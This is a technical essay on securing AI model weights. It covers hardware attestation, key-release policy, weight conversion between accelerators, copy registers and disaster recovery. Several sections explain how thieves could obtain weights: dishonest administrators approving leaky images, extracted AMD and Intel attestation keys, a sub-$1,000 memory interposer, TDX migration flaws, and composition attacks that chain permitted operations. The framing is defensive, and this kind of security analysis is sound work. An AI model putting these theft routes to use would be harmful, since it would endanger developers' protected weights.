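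Here R is the set of chip makers the developer trusts, M is the set of approved measurements and v is the oldest acceptable firmware version. Each chip maker certifies the keys in its chips with its own root key, and the verifier follows the certificates back to that root key. A thief can get the data key by changing this rule, forging the evidence or breaking into a machine that has already passed.

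According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, attestation must cover everything that can read the plaintext weights. This includes the inference software, which is large and changes often. The policy can also allow the virtual machine to save weights to its own encrypted storage, which creates another copy at the partner's site.

A machine that already has the key keeps it if the developer later tightens the rule. For example, if the developer removes a faulty image from the approved list, a virtual machine already running that image can keep using the weights until somebody shuts it down. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want organizations to keep checking attestation while a system runs, and to record the results in a log that reveals tampering.

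### Who can change the policy

In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner defines the approved measurements and release conditions, and a key-release authority implements them. The authority controls the reference values, the verifier's policy and the key management system's configuration. NVIDIA says the architecture does not protect against a compromised attestation or key-release administrator.

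Suppose a dishonest administrator writes a serving program that also copies the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk. The administrator adds the program's measurement to the reference values and runs the program on a genuine, fully updated server. The attestation is accurate and every check passes, so the key broker sends the data key. A measurement is usually a hash of 32 or 48 bytes, so adding one entry that size is enough to let the administrator export 2 terabytes of weights. If the server were inside a Weight Enclave, the bandwidth cap would still slow the theft, but the administrator could instead approve a server outside the enclave.

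Other parties can also let the weights out. NVIDIA's documentation defines every role below except the chip maker's. The last column follows from what each party controls.

| Role | What it controls | How it could let the weights out |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The image and the release policy | Approving an image that leaks the weights |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy and key management system | Approving a program or machine of its own |
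| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | The attestation program and measurement tools | Shipping tools that miss a malicious change |
| Data center operator | Servers, networks and physical access | Attacking the hardware |
| Chip maker | Device certificates and firmware signatures | Certifying a key that is not in a chip, or signing firmware that reports false measurements |

NVIDIA does not trust the data center operator with plaintext weights or keys, but the operator can still switch the machines off. By default, the key-release authority does not administer the hosts or virtual machines, so a dishonest administrator at that authority would need a server from elsewhere or the operator's help. This separation is weaker if the operator's own staff run the on-premises key management system, so a developer should check whether they do.

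Software updates make the policy harder to guard. Each new version of the image has a different measurement, which somebody has to approve before the machines can restart with that version. The cardholders for an nShield HSM may meet a few times a year, but the people who approve images might have to approve a new one every week. They can easily fall into approving whatever the engineering team sends them.

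Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize privileged operations, especially those involving the most sensitive models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one must be from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft lets each organization decide which commands this covers, and changes to the release policy should clearly be included. The approvers also need to be able to tell what a measurement represents. NVIDIA suggests source code review, outside audits and reproducible builds for deployments that need high assurance. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program, so each approver can independently check that the measurement matches the code they reviewed.

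### Emergency access

Operators often want a "break-glass" path, a way to bypass the ordinary controls in an emergency. In NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the developer's image has no interactive administrator access, and any break-glass path needs separate approval. The danger of such a path depends on what it gives access to.

An emergency login to the virtual machine would let an engineer read the weights in memory. But if the login is part of the image, it changes the image's measurement, so the developer can tell which machines have it. The developer could keep a separate repair image for diagnosing faults and never approve it to receive the data key.

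An override in the key service is more dangerous because it would release the data key without attestation, so any computer could receive it. Operators may still want one because no machine can restart with the model while the verifier is down. Running several verifiers would deal with most failures, and the developer could leave the rest to the quorum that guards its backups. In guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST advises organizations to consider the risk of requiring two people when public safety depends on an immediate response, but restarting an inference service will rarely be that urgent.

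### Sending the conditions along with the model

A developer that supplies models to many customers may have to write its release conditions separately for each customer's key service. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, has proposed an open format for these conditions, the Weight Custody Manifest. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the manifest puts the release conditions beside the model. A customer can then run the model next to its own sensitive records, while the developer allows only an approved serving program to access the model. Each release applies to one running instance of the program, changing a single measurement changes the decision, and the authorization has to stay current.

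Even with a common format, someone must decide who may write the conditions. Anyone who can issue a manifest that key services accept has the same power as the dishonest administrator. Old manifests could also be a problem, much as old smartcards are for nShield. If a developer approved a faulty program in March and withdrew it in April, a customer might still have the March manifest. Requiring current authorization should limit this problem if the key service can reliably check the date.

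The foundation also argues that an open format needs independent implementations, and the manifest is at an early stage. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips. The demonstration can show that the software decides correctly when the evidence is true, but the best-known attacks on attestation produce false evidence, which the same software would accept.

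### One chip's key, any destination

Cloud companies often move a running virtual machine from one server to another, for example to repair the first server. This migration also moves the contents of the machine's memory, including any keys and weights. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), a TEE for virtual machines, lets the source processor encrypt the memory so that only the destination processor can read it. The source first checks a chain of certificates that leads from the destination's keys, through a key unique to the destination chip, to AMD's root key.

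Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, used firmware flaws to extract the unique keys of three AMD Epyc server processors. With one such key, an attacker can create valid certificates for a destination with no protection. A dishonest administrator at a cloud company could then start a migration to that destination and decrypt the memory that the source sends, even if the source worked correctly and its firmware had no flaws. The key could come from any SEV processor, so the attacker could buy one and extract its key at home.

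An attacker can also use the same key to steal secrets during provisioning. SEV customers commonly send a disk encryption key to a new virtual machine after checking its attestation, just as a key service sends the data key for a model. Buhren and colleagues showed that a dishonest cloud company could pass this check on a machine without SEV and receive the disk key.

Customers could forbid migration in a policy, but Buhren and colleagues expected most to allow it because high availability depends on migration. SEV also let a cloud company mark its own servers with an optional certificate, somewhat like a Luna security domain. This did not protect against the dishonest administrator, because the researchers assumed the administrator could get the certificate signed too.

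AMD fixed the flaws with new firmware. But the processors still accepted the old firmware, because its AMD signature was valid, so an attacker could reinstall it and extract the key. The researchers examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had revoked the signing key. Customers could not check the firmware version, because the chip's key was the same for every version. The release rule therefore could not enforce the condition version(x) ≥ v. Buhren and colleagues proposed a design in which a chip could become trustworthy again after a firmware flaw. In AMD's later SEV-SNP, the attestation key depends on both the chip's secret and the firmware version, so an attacker cannot use a key stolen through an old flaw to impersonate newer firmware.

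### Theft after a successful check

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) also protects virtual machines, and version 1.5 added live migration, which moves a machine while it keeps running. A small helper virtual machine on each server checks the other server's attestation against a migration policy. If both checks pass, the helpers exchange the session keys that protect the migrating machine's memory in transit.

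Google and Intel reviewed this version in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities, one of which let a malicious host take over a protected virtual machine completely. The host could interfere with the import so that the machine was treated as debuggable, which gave the host access to its memory. A single server could act as both source and destination, so the attacker did not need a second one.

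Migration can happen at any time, so an attacker could wait until attestation has succeeded and the secrets are in memory, according to researchers quoted by Kovacs in SecurityWeek. By then, a key service would have checked the machine correctly and sent the data key, with no sign of an attack.

Intel has patched all five vulnerabilities, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the project, adds that Google flagged another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. Intel's helper software enforces the migration policy, but the review did not cover this software, which Google considered unready.

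An earlier review by Microsoft and Intel, which also covered live migration, examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities, three of which broke TDX's central guarantee that a virtual machine's data stays confidential and intact. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) announced further flaws in TDX firmware that could let a privileged host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google had already updated its servers. The new features in version 1.5 added nearly 35,000 lines of code to the TDX module, including about 8,000 for the tables and settings that migration requires, so more flaws would not be surprising.

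Swidowski and colleagues advised customers to make sure that migration was switched off until every server had been patched. They warned that even after that, a badly written migration policy could let a virtual machine move to a server with known flaws. A developer could enforce the first piece of advice by releasing keys only to virtual machines whose attestation reports show that they don't permit migration.

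Leaving migration off permanently probably makes sense for model weights. A database may need to move without interruption because its memory holds recent changes, but the weights on an inference server do not change, so a replacement server can attest, receive the data key and load the same encrypted file. Users would have to resend any requests that were in progress, but the developer would have one less path to defend.

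### Physical access for under $1,000

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on current server processors, announced in October 2025, that requires physical access. The researchers built a device that connects to a server's memory and records the data passing to and from the processor. They spent less than $1,000, mostly on secondhand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

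The data the researchers recorded was encrypted deterministically, so the same value in the same place always produced the same ciphertext. They worked out secret keys by matching repeated ciphertexts to known values, without breaking the cipher. They extracted the key its attestation depends on from an Intel server whose attestation status was fully up to date. They could then sign a report stating that any machine was genuine and protected. They also extracted other signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP.

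Chuang and colleagues also used the attack against a GPU deployment, running GPU workloads without TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They did this in part by presenting another computer's GPU evidence as their own. A fresh nonce alone does not prevent this, because a real GPU elsewhere can answer the verifier's request. The verifier must also confirm that the GPU and the processor are in the same machine, and here it relied on the processor's evidence for that.

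A thief with an extracted key could ask a developer's key service for the data key. If the rule accepted any up-to-date Intel processor with an approved measurement, only the key broker's check on who was asking could stop the thief. With the data key, the thief could decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

The researchers showed a similar attack on Secret Network, a blockchain in which every machine holds the same master key inside a TEE. They extracted a key from one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which let them read the whole network's confidential data. A fleet of inference servers that share a data key has the same weakness.

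The chip makers do not regard such attacks as flaws in their products. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel also kept its earlier position in its *TEE.fail* (2025), and NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from its reference architecture. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. The makers chose deterministic encryption partly so that a TEE could protect up to a terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes in an older design for personal computers.

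The chip makers' position is reasonable if the server's operator is trustworthy and guards the building. But a developer that runs its model in a partner's data center uses a TEE largely because it does not fully trust the partner, whose staff can open the servers.

Chuang and colleagues describe two defenses, which are to verify that a server is in a secure location and to accept only listed processors. The second adds another condition to the release rule:

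id(x) ∈ D

where D is the list of processors that the developer knows to be in secure buildings. A key extracted from a processor bought secondhand would then be useless. The thief would need physical access to a listed processor, although a key taken from one could support false attestations elsewhere until the developer removed that processor from the list. The list also has to change whenever a server fails or the developer adds capacity, and anyone who can add to it can approve a machine in the wrong building. It therefore needs the same protection as the reference values.

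### Chips from several makers

Large developers use more than one kind of accelerator. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, and OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom. Each maker has its own root key, firmware and way of producing evidence. The developer has to add each maker to R, the set of makers that its key service trusts.

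Support for confidential computing was very uneven in early 2026, when elsiejang1 compared the public documentation.

| Accelerator | Protection on the chip itself | What else the protection relied on |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and Blackwell | A TEE with its own attestation | The main processor's TEE |
| AMD Instinct | No TEE | AMD's SEV on the main processor and an encrypted link to it |
| Google TPU v7 | A root of trust and secure boot, but no memory encryption | Confidential virtual machines on the main processor |
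| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No memory encryption comparable to NVIDIA's | Amazon's Nitro system, which isolates servers and can attest to their software |

Even NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its memory during use, although it controls access to it. The H100's generation, Hopper, also did not support confidential computing for large-scale training. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption between GPUs. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative said that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing and that Google might add it to the roadmap if more customers asked for it. More than a year earlier, Google DeepMind's safety framework had listed TPUs with this capability under its highest security level.

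A thief needs to copy the weights from only one place, so elsiejang1 argues that they are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that runs them. Giving each type of chip a separate data key would not help much, because every key decrypts the same weights.

Diversity works the opposite way in the draft SL5 standard's network rules. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on each link between facilities, so an attacker has to defeat both. With two approved types of accelerator, an attacker needs to defeat only one. Suppose, for illustration, that each product has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that both encryptors are flawed is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, while the chance that at least one of the two accelerators is flawed is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

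A developer could keep its most sensitive models on one type of chip, though elsiejang1 expects this to become harder as fleets grow more varied. But if researchers broke that chip's attestation and the developer had to stop trusting it, no approved machine could start those models. To move to another type of chip, the developer would have to convert the weights as well as approve the new hardware.

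Using only NVIDIA accelerators still requires trusting more than one maker, because the GPU's evidence leads back to NVIDIA and the processor's leads back to Intel or AMD. Requiring both pieces of evidence is not equivalent to the arrangement with two encryptors, because the two pieces are not independent. Even on Blackwell, memory isolation and code checking depend on the processor's TEE, according to Thiergart and colleagues. This helps explain why an attack on Intel's attestation could defeat NVIDIA's.

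### Hardware identity in SL5 and the secure weight module

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to prove its identity without relying on the host computer. Each accelerator would sign measurements of its own firmware with an identity key from the factory, and accelerators would authenticate each other before exchanging data. A thief who had extracted a processor's attestation key could not use it to impersonate such an accelerator.

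The draft also extends tamper protection to every place where sensitive data is in plaintext during computation, including the accelerator's cores and memory, and suggests that the hardware might erase its data when it detects an intruder. Hardware that meets this requirement should be much harder to attack with a cheap recording device. The draft calls the identity key unforgeable, but experience with SEV is a reason for caution. AMD's chip keys also came from secrets set in the hardware, and a firmware flaw exposed them. Thiergart and colleagues would have accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, but AMD's vulnerable firmware had a valid signature, so the accelerator also has to refuse old versions.

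All of this depends on the manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that someone who altered the chips during production could add a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They call for anti-tamper measures throughout design and manufacturing, and for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use. But an inspection might not reveal that someone had copied identity keys at the factory.

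The secure weight module (SWM) addresses what happens after the weights arrive. Gekker and colleagues' expert ranking of AI security priorities placed it eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth. However secure the SWM is, the developer still has to make sure the module is genuine before loading the weights. The module therefore needs an identity at least as reliable as the one in the SL5 draft.

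The module might need to prove its identity less often, though, because the developer can write to its store only once. Staff could inspect each module at a guarded site, load the weights there and then ship the sealed module to the data center. A few careful human decisions would replace a key service's automatic check at every restart. But every new module would have to go through the loading site, which would slow repairs and expansion.

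The developer would still want to check a module's identity after installation, because somebody could swap it in transit. But an imitation would receive only users' requests, not the weights. The thief would have the original module, but would still have to break it open to get the weights.

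## What does moving weights to a different kind of accelerator involve?

Developers often have to change a model's weights before a new kind of accelerator can run them well, or at all. A key, by contrast, is the same string of bits on every HSM, so an owner who changes suppliers only has to move it safely. Most changes to weights require them to be in plaintext, so the developer has to decrypt the model somewhere and run a large amount of software on it.

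### Splitting, rounding, rearranging and compiling

The largest models do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers split them across several. Many models contain groups of weights called experts and use only a few experts at a time. The example command in *Inference code for DeepSeek models* converts a model with 384 experts into files for eight accelerators, which puts 48 experts on each. With sixteen accelerators, each would hold 24, and the developer would need a new set of files. Developers can also cut individual matrices into strips, one per accelerator.

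The new accelerator may also work best with a different number format. Developers commonly train with 16 bits per weight and then reduce the weights to 8 or 4 bits, a process called quantization. Typically, the weights in a small block share a scale s, and the file stores a rounded value q for each weight w:

q = round(w ÷ s)
w ≈ s × q

Four bits allow only 16 values of q, and competing formats use them differently. MXFP4 has one scale for every 32 weights, while NVIDIA's NVFP4 has one for every 16. Two accelerators that both support 4-bit weights may therefore need different files.

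Some quantization methods also run sample text through the model to find which weights matter most. *GLM 5.3 W4AFP8*, a converted version of another Chinese model, used 128 samples from coding sessions, each 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) long. A machine doing this kind of conversion must be able to run the model as well as rewrite its weights.

An accelerator reads weights fastest when they are stored in a particular order in memory, and this order varies between designs. A compiler also has to translate the model's operations into instructions for the new chip.

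| Change | Does it need plaintext weights? |
|---|---|
| Moving whole experts between accelerators | No, if the developer encrypted each expert separately |
| Cutting matrices into different strips | Yes, unless the encrypted blocks happen to match the new strips |
| Changing the number format | Yes |
| Rearranging the memory layout | Yes, in most cases |
| Compiling | Not in principle, because the compiler needs only the shapes of the matrices, but the compiled file often includes the weights |

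### One model on five kinds of machine

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro for anyone to download in April 2026. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion weights. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, it would take up 3.2 terabytes:

1.6 × 10¹² weights × 2 bytes = 3.2 × 10¹² bytes

The first version DeepSeek released takes only about 865 gigabytes, because the experts use 4 bits per weight and the rest of the model uses 8. This figure comes from vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model on NVIDIA and AMD hardware with the open-source program vLLM. A second guide, vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, covers Huawei's accelerators. The table gives one arrangement from the guides for each kind of machine.

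| Machines | Weight file | How the weights are split |
|---|---|---|
| One with eight NVIDIA H200 or B300 GPUs | DeepSeek's own | Experts divided among the GPUs, other weights copied to each |
| Two with four NVIDIA GB200 GPUs each | DeepSeek's own | Experts divided among all eight GPUs, other weights copied to each |
| One with eight AMD MI355X GPUs | DeepSeek's own | Matrices cut into eight strips |
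| Two Huawei Atlas 800 A3 servers | A separate 4-bit version | Experts divided among all accelerators, other matrices cut into 16 strips |
| Four Huawei Atlas 800 A2 servers | A separate 4-bit version | Experts divided among all accelerators, other matrices cut into eight strips |

DeepSeek's file works on both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs without prior conversion because vLLM splits and rearranges the weights as it loads them. The serving machine does this work on plaintext weights. Huawei's accelerators need a separately quantized file.

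Some owners convert the model even when they could use the original file. NVIDIA (2026) published an NVFP4 version in August, and AMD has also made one. AMD's *DeepSeek V4 Pro NVFP4* reports that the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 95.38% to 94.77%. The drop may be due to chance, since vLLM lists a standard error of 0.58 percentage points for its own run of the test. But a mathematics score is little evidence of how a converted model responds to dangerous requests, so a developer would still have to repeat at least some safety tests.

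### Compiled models across GPU generations

TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for inference, turns a model into a file called an engine. By default, an engine works only on the type of GPU it was built on, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility*. The file records the version number of that GPU's architecture and fails to load on a GPU with a different number.

Developers can choose one of two compatibility modes when they build the engine. One covers every architecture since Ampere, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. The other covers only GPUs with the same architecture version number, and generally runs faster. Both can slow the model down, because the compiler has to leave out features that some of the GPUs lack.

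Newer software can also make an engine unusable. According to NVIDIA's *Support Matrix*, TensorRT 10 can run suitably built engines from version 8, and TensorRT 11 can run those from version 10 but not version 8. For one group of engines that customers will eventually have to rebuild, NVIDIA's advice is to "keep your source models".

A developer who archived only the compiled engine could lose the ability to run the model within a few hardware generations, even if the key and ciphertext are intact. The archive should contain the weights in a documented format, along with a description of the architecture.

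NVIDIA also warns customers never to load an engine from an untrusted source, because engines contain executable code. Someone who tampered with a converted model could run their own code on the new machines, which hold the weights in plaintext. The developer should therefore sign converted models as well as backups.

### Converting on the old accelerator

The old accelerators already hold the weights in plaintext, so converting them there would not expose them to another machine. But an old accelerator would then have to encrypt the converted weights for the new one and output them, which is an export function. This function would have the weakness Clulow found in PKCS #11 unless the old accelerator could check that the public key it received belonged to an approved device.

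The old accelerator would also need software to convert its weights for a chip that may not have existed when the accelerator was designed. It could instead export its weights unchanged and leave the conversion to the new accelerator. This makes the old accelerator simpler, but it still needs an export function, and the new one needs conversion software.

Quality may also suffer, because an accelerator that serves a quantized model has only the rounded weights, and rounding them again for the new hardware can give a worse result than rounding the original weights once. For example, 0.46 rounds to 0 as a whole number, but if it is first rounded to 0.5, it then rounds to 1.

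An inference-only secure weight module (SWM) cannot convert the weights. The chip that Gekker and colleagues describe has no instructions for rounding or reordering them. It also could not store or export a converted copy, because its store is write-once and its fixed pathways keep weight data away from the outputs. If the designers relaxed these restrictions to allow conversion and export, an intruder could use the same function to take the weights.

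### Permitted operations that add up to a theft

Thiergart and colleagues warn that limiting the accelerator to a short list of approved operations is not enough to make conversion safe, because an intruder who controls the host computer could leak data by combining operations that are each authorized. They call this a composition attack.

Suppose an accelerator may multiply a matrix of weights W by an input and copy results to the host. Inference needs both operations. If the input is the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, the result is the weights themselves:

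W × I = W

The intruder could then copy this result to the host without having used a single unapproved operation.

Thiergart and colleagues write that current accelerators have no mechanism against composition attacks, and suggest two approaches. One is to have the accelerator's firmware check the whole sequence of operations. In *Ascend-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) built such a system on a Huawei Ascend 910A. The accelerator checks the model's tasks and programs before running them, which prevents the host from inserting an extra copying step. Before decrypting anything, it also cuts off the host's access to the accelerator's memory. The system slowed inference by only 0.028% on one 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The researchers did not consider side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

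The other approach is to combine many operations into one larger program and verify that it cannot leak data, alone or together with other approved programs.

Both approaches are poorly suited to conversion, because a legitimate conversion reads every weight, transforms it and writes it out, which is also what a thief would do. The main difference is who can decrypt the output, so the accelerator would have to check the destination's key as well as the operations. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether these approaches are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and research into how models work. They do not mention conversion, which may be the hardest case.

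### A separate conversion machine

A developer can keep conversion software off the serving accelerators by running it on a separate machine, which receives the data key after attestation, like any other machine. Dhar and colleagues describe a precedent from the chip company Graphcore, in which a special compiler in a clean room turns a model into an encrypted file that only the accelerator opens. They consider the system impractical for large models because it needs major hardware changes and does not support interactive use. Interactive use matters less for conversion, which happens once for each model and type of chip.

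The main disadvantage is how much software the developer has to trust. The machine needs a machine-learning framework, a quantization library and the new chip maker's compiler, all of which change often and come partly from outside the company. It also needs a lot of memory. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* warns that one conversion of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs enough memory to hold all the weights at 16 bits, plus working space. The same procedure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would put more than 3.2 terabytes of plaintext in one place.

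A bandwidth cap offers little protection here, because the machine has to output an entire model. The developer could instead give the conversion software no network connection and send all its output through a separate encryptor. The encryptor would use a key that only the new fleet could obtain and that the conversion software could not change. A malicious compiler could then leak only what it could signal through the size and timing of the output. The encryptor would also be small enough to audit thoroughly, unlike the compiler.

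The encryptor would not stop a malicious compiler from altering the model or adding code to it. To detect this, the developer could repeat the conversion on a second machine with separately built software and compare the results. The comparison is simple if the conversion always produces identical files. Otherwise, the developer has to compare how the two versions behave, which could miss a change that affects only rare requests.

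The draft SL5 standard would slow conversion on a machine in a Weight Enclave. Every program must be tested and signed before it runs there, and Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding, so engineers could not fix a failed conversion on the spot. They could rehearse outside the enclave with random weights in matrices of the same shape, which should reveal most crashes and memory shortages but not a loss of accuracy.

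### Converting from the master copy

The conversion machine can get the weights from an old accelerator or from a high-precision master copy. Only the master copy works with an SWM, because it does not require the old accelerators to have an export function.

Starting from the 16-bit master also avoids rounding the weights twice. *GLM 5.3 W4AFP8* was made this way for that reason, although an 8-bit release was available. The model's page, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion weights, which would take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits. An 8-bit version, *GLM 5.3 FP8*, takes up 756 gigabytes.

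The developer then has to keep the master copy for as long as it might want to change hardware. A developer that already keeps an encrypted backup needs no additional copy, but has to open the backup for each conversion. Converting the weights for several kinds of accelerator in one session would reduce how often the quorum has to meet, but a chip released later would still require another session.

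Some developers train models for low precision. The Chinese company Moonshot trained *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion weights, to account for 4-bit rounding. The released files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), compared with 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. A developer could store much less data by keeping such a version as the master copy, but might still have to round the weights again for a chip that uses a different 4-bit format.

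With some hardware, the developer has to keep a master copy of the weights. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips with a physical fingerprint that makes the weights run correctly on only one particular chip. It also describes chips from the company Taalas that have a model's weights permanently built into their transistors. These produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU, but their owner can never convert or move the weights. To run the same model on new hardware, the developer needs a copy stored elsewhere. The factory also needs the weights in some form to make the chips, so a thief could steal them there too.

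### Retiring the old fleet

When the new fleet is working, the old machines may still have encrypted weights on their disks. Overwriting or shredding thousands of disks takes time, and staff could miss one. Erasing the data key makes the encrypted weights on every disk unreadable at once. This works only if no plaintext weights ever reached a disk and no other copy of the key survives.

Conversion makes this easier, because the developer has to write new files anyway and can encrypt them under a new data key. If the two fleets shared a key, a thief could decrypt a discarded disk from the old fleet with a key stolen from the new one.

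The developer could retire the old fleet in this order:

1. Test the converted model while the old fleet keeps running. For this period, both fleets hold the model.
2. Remove the old machines from the list that the key service approves. A retired accelerator is still genuine and might otherwise pass attestation for its next owner.
3. Shut the machines down, because a running machine keeps the key and the weights in memory.
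4. Destroy every copy of the old data key, including copies in backups, and any key that could unwrap one.
5. Destroy or sell the hardware.

The fourth step also makes any backup encrypted with the old data key unreadable, so the developer should first check that it can decrypt a backup encrypted with a different key. This is another reason to give backups their own keys.

How an owner retires an SWM depends on how it stores the weights. A write-once store can't be overwritten, so if it holds plaintext weights, the owner has to physically destroy it. If it holds encrypted weights and the module keeps their key in a small erasable memory, the module only has to erase the key. It could do this with the mechanism that Gekker and colleagues want for erasing secrets when someone tampers with the module. A chip with the weights built into its transistors has no key to erase, so its owner has to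 destroy it.

### Accounting for every copy

A device can sign a statement that it has erased its key, and attestation can show that genuine software produced the statement. This evidence covers only that device. Neither it nor any later inspection can prove that nobody copied the key or the weights earlier, so the developer needs a record that starts when the weights are created.

A register of copies could list each copy's location, number format, data key, approver and date of destruction. It would have to include what conversion leaves behind, such as 16-bit working files, failed attempts and compiled engines. It should also cover machines that hold only part of a model. In the NVIDIA arrangements for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, every GPU holds all the non-expert weights.

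Copies missing from the register are hard to find. A search for the master copy's hash would not find a converted version, because every conversion changes the bytes. The page for *GLM-5.3* links to 37 quantized versions. A developer that keeps its weights private would probably make far fewer, but each would have a different hash. A search for weights would also miss encrypted copies, which look like random data.

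The developer can compare the register with the key service's log, and an outside auditor could do the same. Every machine that received a data key should have an entry in the register, and any mismatch between the two records needs investigation. But neither record would show a copy that a machine made after it received the key, unless that machine's software logged it. A thief could also use the register to locate the weights, so it needs strict access controls.

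## How would a developer restore its models after losing a data center?

On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery exploded in a South Korean government data center in Daejeon during work on the backup power supply. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours. According to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, the fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat. One of the destroyed systems was G-Drive, where officials stored their work files. It had no backup, so the government lost 858 terabytes of data. A ministry source blamed the lack of a backup on the drive's size. An AI developer could not plausibly give the same reason, because a 2-terabyte model is about 430 times smaller than G-Drive.

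The other 95 systems had backups, but Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported that none of the destroyed systems had disaster recovery (servers elsewhere that could take over). The 95 systems' owners still had their data but needed new machines to run them on.

Planners set a separate target for each of these problems. The recovery point objective is how much recent work an organization can accept losing, measured in time. The recovery time objective is how long the outage may last. A year after the fire, the South Korean government set a recovery time objective of one hour for its most important systems, 최 (2026) reported in *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*. Because some important systems had come back late, it also now ranks systems by their effect on people's lives instead of their number of users, according to 한 (2026) in *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편*. A developer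 with dozens of models would need to rank them in advance too.

The recovery point is easy to meet for a finished model. Its weights no longer change, so a backup from the day of release stays current. A model still in training keeps changing, so the developer loses any training done since the last surviving checkpoint.

### When several sites fail together

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, designed so that one can fail without taking down the others. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged it. The UAE region lost two of its three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that this defeated the standard recovery plan of spreading a system across several zones.

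The nearest working site later failed too. On 2 March, the software company Kong was moving its UAE services to Bahrain's two undamaged zones, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Customers of the database company MongoDB could then no longer migrate, back up or restore their systems there, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

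On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

A backup site therefore needs to be outside the range of whatever might destroy the first one, and an attacker, unlike a fire, can choose which sites to hit. In October 2026, a Ukrainian drone destroyed thousands of servers at a data center of the Russian company Yandex, the third such strike in four days, according to 윤 (2026), in *드론 한대에 도시 멈췄다…전쟁 표적 된 데이터센터[현실이 된 파이어세일③]*. Thiergart and colleagues expect hostile states to want either to obtain a rival's most advanced models or to stop the rival from having them, so a state that cannot steal a model might try to destroy it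 instead.

### A live replica or a cold backup

A live replica is a second site that already runs the model. A cold backup is an encrypted copy that nobody can run until somebody releases its key.

| | Live replica | Encrypted cold backup |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resume service | Minutes, if the second site has spare capacity | Hours if machines are ready, months if they are not |
| Usable copies in normal times | One on every group of machines that serves the model | None |
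| What a successful intruder gains | The weights, or the key that decrypts them | Ciphertext |
| Effect of a corrupted or tampered file | May spread to both sites | Older copies survive |

A developer that serves a model to the public probably already has live replicas at several sites, because it needs many machines and has reasons to spread them out. It still needs enough spare capacity at the remaining sites to serve the users of a lost one. With n equal sites, each can use at most (n − 1)/n of its capacity in normal operation, which is half with two sites and three quarters with four.

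More replicas protect against loss but make theft easier. Suppose each site independently has a 5% chance per year of being destroyed and a 5% chance of leaking the weights. Adding a second site cuts the chance of losing every copy from 5% to 0.25% (0.05²) but raises the chance of at least one leak from 5% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). An encrypted backup in place of the second site reduces the risk of loss about as much, and a thief gains nothing from it without the key.

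As a compromise, a developer can keep a standby site that has the encrypted weights and suitable accelerators but receives the data key, through attestation, only after a disaster. The developer can use those accelerators for experiments and stop the experiments in an emergency.

Standby sites matter most for unreleased models. Such a model may run in only one building, with no replicas elsewhere, and it may also be the model that thieves most want.

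### Moving weights between enclaves

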